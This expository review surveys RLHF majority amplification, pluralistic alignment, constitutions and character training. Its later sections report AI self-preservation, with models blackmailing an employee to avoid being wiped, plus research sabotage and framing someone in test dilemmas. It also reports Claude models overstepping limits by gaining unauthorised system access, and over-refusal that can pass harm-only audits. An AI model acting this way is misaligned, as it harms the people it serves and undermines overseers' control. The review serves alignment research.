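One-sided training data can come from people who disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that developers usually combine several raters' labels by majority vote. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer the detailed plan, and the split is the same on every similar question. After the vote, the detailed plan wins every comparison, as if all 100 raters had preferred it.

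Optimization can enlarge a majority even if the reward model represents the split correctly, as in the earlier example of two answers whose scores differ by 0.1. That example assumed the base model gives both answers equally often. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where the base model gives one answer more often.

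With a KL penalty at λ = 1, the trained model's odds equal the raters' odds multiplied by the base model's odds. Suppose 70% of raters prefer apples to oranges, and the base model already picks apples 80% of the time. The trained model's odds of picking apples are then 7/3 × 4, or about 9.3 to 1, so it picks them 90% of the time. If the base model picks apples only 20% of the time, the trained model picks them 37% of the time, so it usually picks oranges even though most raters prefer apples.

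At λ = 1, the model therefore reproduces the raters' split only if the base model gives both replies equal probability. Xiao and colleagues found that this is rare. When they sampled two replies from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suggest that length may be responsible, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer replies are usually much less likely, whatever opinion they express.

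Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that each reply's probability is proportional to exp(reward). In the small model OPT-1.3B, this produced mostly meaningless text, much as a strong entropy bonus can in RLVR. The researchers then limited the bonus to replies to which the base model assigned a reasonably high probability. This kept the text readable and brought the models closer to the reward model's preferences than ordinary RLHF did. For Llama-2-7B, the KL divergence from those preferences was 1.57, compared with 2.23 under ordinary RLHF.

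In Dierking and colleagues' RLHF runs at λ = 1,000, when 75% of the labels favoured one side, the models took that side on 93% of neutral questions, compared with 92% when all the labels favoured it. The reward models trained on the 75% split had learned to score the majority side higher on almost every question, including most of the training questions where the label favoured the other side.

When only 55% of the labels favoured the trained side, the models took that side on 70% of neutral questions. Judging by their published scores, the reward models preferred the majority side on about two thirds of the test questions, so most of the increase happened before the language model was trained. The researchers simulated disagreement by reversing the labels on some questions, so no single question had split labels. If raters had split 55 to 45 on every question and a majority vote had decided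 each label, the training data would have been the same as if they had all agreed.

### Setting the share of each perspective

Dierking and colleagues' remedy is the target mix of perspectives described earlier, which they put into practice as stance-distribution matching. In its strict form, training maximises the usual RLHF objective under the constraint

KL(P‖T) ≤ ε

where P is the share of each perspective in the model's answers, T is the target share, and ε is how much deviation the developer allows.

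The best model under this constraint is the one closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum. Its distance from that optimum has two parts:

KL(model‖RLHF) = KL(P‖P_RLHF) + average KL within each perspective

The constraint applies only to P. Keeping the relative odds of answers within each perspective unchanged makes the last term zero, so the best model does exactly that. It multiplies every answer's probability by the new share of its perspective divided by the old share. Here is an invented example with a target of 50% for each side and no deviation allowed:

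| Answer | Ordinary RLHF | With the target |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan, well argued | 60% | 33.3% |
| Detailed plan, poorly argued | 30% | 16.7% |
| Open itinerary, well argued | 8% | 40% |
| Open itinerary, poorly argued | 2% | 10% |

Among answers that argue for the detailed plan, well-argued ones are still twice as common as poor ones. Among those that argue for the open itinerary, they are still four times as common. The reward still favors better answers within each side, but it no longer determines how often each side appears.

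If the developer allows some deviation, each share is proportional to P_RLHF^(1−a) × T^a, where a is between 0 and 1 and rises as the constraint tightens. In the example, a = 0.5 gives 75% and 25%. A fixed-weight penalty protected the less favoured answer well in the earlier example, where the scores differed by only 0.1, but it protects much less when the gap is large. With a penalty weight of 1 and a reward gap of 5 points, the less favoured side ends up with 0.7% of answers as λ grows, even if its target is 50%.

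Dierking and colleagues tested a looser version. One language model decides which prompts are relevant to a scale and rates the sampled answers to those prompts on it. Training compares the target with the ratings pooled over all the relevant prompts. A model could therefore recommend a detailed plan for every trip and an improvised schedule for every party, and still match a 50/50 target. The researchers argue that the overall proportions matter more than varied answers to one repeated request. But their theorems apply to each prompt separately and don't cover the pooled version.

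Two tests trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The first rewarded achievement while setting a target for power distance. The model's average probability of choosing achievement rose from 43% to 97%, and its KL divergence from the power-distance target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The second rewarded indulgence and set a target for individualism. The probability of choosing indulgence rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The second test improved less, partly because many questions about individualism also involve enjoyment, so the reward and the target conflicted. Neither test measured whether the models could still take a side on request.

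The targets could encourage caricature. Neither included any balanced answers, and the power-distance target put half the answers at the two most extreme ratings. On individualism, most of the improvement came from a fall in neutral answers from 24% to 14%. Matching such a target could replace one caricature with two opposite ones. A developer using this method has to choose how strongly the answers express each side as well as how often each side appears.

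### A firm default or a wide range

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to accommodate people with different values:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable positions, possibly in one answer. (The Overton window is the range of views that a society considers acceptable.)
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully takes whichever perspective the prompt requests.
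- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

Default collapse reduces distributional pluralism, and stance-distribution matching is meant to restore a version of it, using proportions the developer chooses. Recognition training restores steerable pluralism. An assistant that lays out both sides every time has Overton pluralism, even if all its answers are nearly identical. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model directly for Overton pluralism.

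These aims also require deciding whose views count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, groups methods by whether they refer to a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. A 50/50 target for travel advice might suit one country and misrepresent another.

The case for a firm default is that value training is meant to make some behaviour reliable. A company that trains its assistant not to help with fraud wants it to refuse every time, even when a user asks it to adopt a fraudster's perspective. Sorensen and colleagues, who argue for pluralism, accept that random variation is undesirable when behaviour needs tight control and that developers may want to prevent models from being steered toward hateful views.

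Pluralism also has problems. Presenting positions as equally reasonable can create false balance, and matching a population's opinions reproduces the harmful ones in proportion to how common they are. Steering a model toward a broadly defined group can produce a stereotype of that group.

The argument for training a model to express a range of values is that one default can't suit everyone. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that companies' need for scale, consistency and ease of use favours a single coherent pattern of answers, which smooths over legitimate differences between people. If users can't move a model away from that pattern, the model serves only people who already share its values. It would also be a poor tool for a debater who wants to practise against the other side's best arguments.

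Training a separate model for each group has side effects. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, adapted four models to 13 US demographic groups. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, DPO raised how often a model chose its own group's answer from 29% to 41%. But models trained for Democrats improved more than those trained for Republicans, and the gap between them roughly doubled. The models' sycophancy also changed differently depending on the group, even though the test prompts contained no information about the user's identity.

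A central question in the dispute is whether a model can have a firm default and still be steerable. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, both DPO with a low λ and SFT followed by recognition training produced models that had a firm default and could take the other side on request. For a question like how to plan a trip, that combination should satisfy both camps. They still disagree about which values users should be able to override. When a model is trained to refuse to help with fraud, for example, a loss of steerability is the intended result.

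### From small scales to real assistants

Dierking and colleagues designed their experiments to test the direction of an effect, and they make no claims about cultural behaviour outside CDEval. They ran each configuration only once. Every run also trained the model toward one side in a single format, whereas commercial assistants are trained with many aims and kinds of example.

The choice between two actions is also artificial. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 a sample of 60 CDEval questions without the two options, about five sixths of its answers were balanced. A forced choice can therefore reveal a preference that users would rarely notice in conversation.

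Released models show a milder loss of steerability. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with their instruction-tuned versions. Many of the tasks required a model to adapt to one person, for example by predicting their next survey answer from earlier ones. The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On tests of general ability, it was better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2, so tuning hadn't simply made the models worse at using examples.

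This makes it more likely that the effect exists outside Dierking and colleagues' set-up, but it doesn't show that training on values is the cause. Instruction tuning changes many things at once, and inferring a person's views from a few answers is a different skill from following a stated principle.

Spectrum tuning, the remedy tested in the same study, trains a base model on descriptions, each followed by many outputs from the same source, such as one person's survey answers. At first the model has to spread its probability over everything that fits the description, but it can narrow its predictions as more outputs appear. In 15 comparisons on data from new sources, the tuned model was as accurate as the base model in 10, more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 2.

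The models in Dierking and colleagues' experiments probably lost nearly all their steerability because the training data included no requests for the opposing side. Ordinary post-training data is likely to include requests to argue a position or write as someone else, which should help preserve steerability in the same way that recognition training restored it. The risk is probably greatest when a developer finishes with a narrow round of value training that leaves out such requests.

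## Teaching a value through reasons and varied examples

Dierking and colleagues trained their models on multiple-choice answers, which show what to choose but not why. Developers can also train a model on advice, essays and stories that explain a value and show how it applies in many settings. Experiments at Anthropic suggest that such material changes behaviour in a wider range of situations, but the experiments didn't test whether it also prevents caricature.

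### Constitutions and character training

A constitution is a written statement of how a model should act and why. Anthropic has written one for its Claude models, and OpenAI's Model Spec serves a similar purpose. Developers can use a constitution to write or revise training examples or to judge replies. They can also train a model on the constitution itself.

Character training is post-training that shapes an assistant's personality and apparent values, such as curiosity or open-mindedness. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presented the first open version of the method. Each of its constitutions is a list of about ten first-person statements, whereas Anthropic's 2023 constitution consisted of instructions for choosing between two replies.

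A constitution can encourage more of a trait or a suitable amount of it. Maiya and colleagues' constitution for a humorous assistant allows teasing "provided it remains respectful", which sets a limit, but another line encourages humour everywhere, even on serious topics.

### Same action, different reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that an employee who is about to wipe the agent is having an affair. Some models in the agent's role blackmailed the employee.

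In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used these dilemmas to compare kinds of training material. They mostly worked with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the dilemmas. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 took the harmful option, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

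| Training material | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well and reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

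The researchers got replies with more reasoning by adding a system prompt about values during generation, which they deleted before training. The AI behaves well in every example, with or without the extra reasoning, so the drop from 15% to 3% must come from something in the replies other than the good behavior. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples per set.

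In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. One user, a security architect for a power grid, asks how much to let automated defences do without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier outage, and suggests different rules for reversible and risky measures.

The advice format had little effect without careful replies. In the full procedure, Claude drafts an answer and then rewrites it using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the trained model still made harmful choices 19% of the time.

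Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from explanations of why an action is right than from examples of the action alone. Their results support this, but rewriting a reply to include reasons can also change its length, tone and recommendations. A stricter test would compare replies that recommend the same action at the same length, with and without reasons.

### Why success on similar cases isn't enough

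Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas similar to those in the test lowered the rate of harmful choices on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on an audit.

Released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like the test and almost never blackmailed. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Anthropic's research summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, while Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of trials. Haiku 4.5 had also trained on dilemmas like the test, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model will behave well elsewhere.

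This is the pattern to expect if a model has learned a value as a set of surface markers. Suppose that every training example contains a secret in an email and a threat to shut the AI down. A model could learn not to coerce people, or it could learn to refuse whenever those two things appear. These invented cases separate the two rules:

| Case | Rule: don't coerce people | Rule: refuse when the markers appear |
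|---|---|---|
| An AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown | refuses | refuses |
| A landlord wants help threatening a tenant | refuses | helps |
| A novelist wants a scene in which an AI blackmails an engineer | helps | refuses |

Both rules give the right answer in the first case, so training on many cases like it does not push the model toward the value rather than the markers. The landlord's request shows that the training was too narrow. The novelist's request shows exaggeration, because the model has become cautious about anything that resembles blackmail.

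An audit that counts only harmful acts can catch the mistake with the landlord but not the one with the novelist. A model could refuse every request, or add a lecture on ethics to every answer, and still get a perfect score. The audits in *Teaching Claude Why* are therefore good evidence against narrowness but weak evidence against caricature.

A model that shows a value only in narrow settings may still have learned the value itself, not just its markers, but fail to apply it when using tools to pursue a goal. Kutasov and colleagues think something like this happened with Claude 4. Its safety training was almost entirely chat, and in unfamiliar agent settings the model seems to have behaved like the AIs in its pretraining text, including those in science fiction.

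One of their experiments fits this account. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name, so the name was evidently a marker that some of the good behaviour depended on.

### Documents and stories

If the model falls back on pretraining text, adding better text of that kind might help. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discuss the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. They trained base models on these documents and then on ordinary chat examples.

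Training on a large set of documents with an emphasis on stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar tests. These figures can't be compared with the 22% and 1% for Sonnet 4, which have different starting points and are averages of three tests. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories described how a character reasoned, handled criticism or set boundaries, often in ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers don't know whether those details mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

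The benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning. But that training used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so it doesn't show whether the benefits would last through long training on something else, such as programming.

Variety in the training tasks also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts to simple chat tasks, without changing the users' requests. The tasks never required the tools, but the model improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas.

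They also tried to keep accidental patterns out of the generated text. They asked for documents in many tones, including some critical of the constitution, banned overused names such as Chen and Sarah, and complained that too many system prompts began with "You are". If a value appears with many surface features, no single feature predicts it well, so the model should be less likely to learn the feature instead of the value.

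This only works for patterns that somebody notices. The reply to the security architect begins by calling the problem "genuinely difficult" and praising the user for thinking carefully. If many of the advice examples began that way, training would probably make these openings more common, even when the problem was easy. Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure whether training had this effect.

### Eleven trained characters

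Maiya and colleagues trained eleven personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, misaligned, and one called "flourishing" that puts the good of humanity first. They used three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. After writing a constitution for each persona, they trained in two stages:

1. **Distillation.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
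2. **Introspection.** The small model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as letters and biographies, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. SFT then trains it on this text.

Distillation can pick up a trait's surface markers, as a steering vector made from a difference of means can, and it can also pick up any habits of the larger model. The introspection stage is meant to add details that the constitution leaves out. Maiya and colleagues report that the conversations were much more varied in style than the reflections, and that including the conversations made the final model's output less repetitive.

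To measure how the model's character had changed, the researchers gave it two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary request, and a judge model guessed which trait it had chosen. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to compute an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each of about 150 traits.

Training strengthened both the models' preferences for some traits and their aversion to others. The loving persona, for instance, chose gentle traits more often and arrogant ones less often, though its constitution describes only the behaviour it should show. The three models also became more alike. The average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. A developer who wants a reliable character would hope for this, but a user would get less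 variety from switching between the models.

These ratings measure how consistently a model chooses a trait, not how strongly it expresses that trait. A model that always chose "supportive" but expressed it moderately would get the same rating as one that always chose it and praised users lavishly.

### Robust and coherent, but perhaps exaggerated

Maiya and colleagues next tried to make the models drop their personas by adding instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They then had a classifier predict the persona from the reply. On average across the models, it succeeded most often with the trained personas. Personas created by a system prompt often disappeared, and those created by steering survived well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

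In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, and the trained model continued after the user wrote "Tell me more". The first two rows of the table show how well the classifier identified the persona in the continuation (1 is perfect). The other rows show how often a judge model rated the fully trained model's replies more coherent than those from another method.

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
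|---|---|---|---|
| Persona identified, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona identified, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

Neither measure can rule out caricature. An exaggerated persona should be easier for a classifier to identify than a subtle one. The coherence measure mainly detects breakdown, and a fluent caricature can still be coherent.

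Robustness can also be unwelcome. Some of the added instructions reasonably asked for a neutral tone. An assistant that stays sarcastic after such a request is less steerable, like the models that stuck to one side of a value disagreement when told to take the other.

Maiya and colleagues say that their models avoid the exaggeration common in similar work, but they support this with examples instead of measurements. In one example, a steered model answers a question about vaccines with a long sarcastic outburst in capital letters, while the trained model mocks the user's internet research in normal sentences. In another, a user is fed up with her husband. A GPT-4o model from an earlier study suggests hiring a hitman, while their misaligned Llama model subtly encourages her to doubt the marriage.

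The examples show that character training can produce a subtler persona, though they don't show how often it does. The researchers set the steering strengths by hand, and weaker steering might have produced a calmer reply about vaccines. The replies about the husband come from different base models and kinds of training.

Another of their examples suggests the opposite. When asked about a neighbour's barking dog, the original Llama suggested checking noise rules, contacting animal control and keeping a record. After distillation toward the nonchalant persona, it still mentioned noise rules and animal control, but in a relaxed tone. After introspection, it dropped most of the practical help and suggested a chat through the fence or enjoying "the free alarm system". This is only one reply, and the constitution did ask for simple advice, but it shows why exaggeration should be tested separately.

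### Does character training stay narrow?

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgment deserves some weight because it comes from a team at Anthropic that investigates why the company's models misbehave, although the source is a statement of research plans, not an experiment.

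It is compatible with much of what Kutasov and colleagues found. Their training on dilemmas like those in the test generalised poorly, and even their better methods left gaps. After training on constitutional documents, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, a gap that remained even in Opus 4.5. The model had learned facts about a character called Claude without fully adopting that character's views.

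Later incidents also show that good results on the blackmail test don't carry over to every setting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

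The blackmail test was designed to reveal a very similar willingness. But later training to complete tasks may have outweighed the value training, so the incidents don't show that value training failed to carry over to these settings. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods are no substitute for rewards that agree with the constitution.

Some evidence also suggests that alignment training can generalise well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

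A model's verbal habits can spread beyond the context they were trained in even when its values don't. OpenAI rewarded a nerdy personality under one system prompt, and mentions of goblins appeared in replies without that prompt. This may be because a word can fit into almost any reply, whereas applying a value in a new situation requires the model to recognise that the value is relevant. However, no experiment has trained the same model on a value and a verbal habit and compared how far each spreads.

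### Values that limit one another

A constitution usually contains several values, and some limit others. Kindness is a reason to praise a friend's novel, but honesty limits the praise to what the novel deserves. Training both values together could plausibly prevent either from becoming a caricature, but this is a conjecture.

Exponential tilting shows when it could work. Let x be the amount of praise in a reply, with a base distribution of N(0,1), and let t be the amount the novel deserves. Kindness adds a to the score for each unit of praise, and honesty subtracts a penalty with weight b for praise that differs from t:

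r(x) = ax − b(x − t)²/2

The tilted distribution is again a normal curve, with

mean = λ(a + bt) / (1 + λb)
variance = 1 / (1 + λb)

With a, b and t all equal to 1, the mean praise is 1.82 at λ = 10 and never exceeds 2, however large λ gets. With kindness alone, the mean at λ = 10 would be 10. Honesty therefore caps the mean at t + a/b, but the reply is still kinder than the novel deserves. Giving honesty four times the weight lowers the cap from 2 to 1.25. The spread also narrows as λ grows, so adding honesty makes the replies vary less in how much they praise.

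Honesty restrains kindness here because its score is highest at the right amount of praise. If the trainer instead rewarded criticism, with a score that fell by c for each unit of praise, the total would be (a − c)x. The replies would become ever more flattering or ever more harsh, depending on whether a or c was larger. The two values could also produce separate markers, such as "I'm so sorry" and "to be brutally honest". A reply can contain both phrases, so training on both values could exaggerate both.

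The existing experiments address this only indirectly. For the replies with more reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues tried system prompts about single values, including honesty, deference to humans and objecting to unjust rules. They also tried a prompt that combined several values and told the model to argue loudly against an unjust rule but leave the final decision to humans. The combined prompt produced the best training data, but it was also broader than the others, and the researchers measured harmful choices rather than exaggeration.

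In Maiya and colleagues' experiments, the loving constitution emphasises validating people's feelings, while the flourishing one includes telling hard truths. The flourishing persona was less inclined toward sycophancy. This is consistent with candour reducing flattery, but the constitutions also differ in many other ways.

Asking for candour also didn't reliably make the models more accurate. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over popular misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and 47.4% with the loving one. Llama's score fell by 3 points with the flourishing persona and hardly changed with the loving one, while Gemma's rose slightly with both.

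Other work has mostly changed one value at a time, as when Herbster and colleagues steered models toward honesty or compassion. A direct test would train one model for kindness, one for honesty and one for both, using the same amount of data. Each would then review stories that independent readers had rated. If the conjecture is right, the model trained on both values should praise weak stories less than the kindness model does and criticize good ones less harshly than the honesty model does. Repeated reviews of the same story would show whether training on both values had made the replies more uniform.
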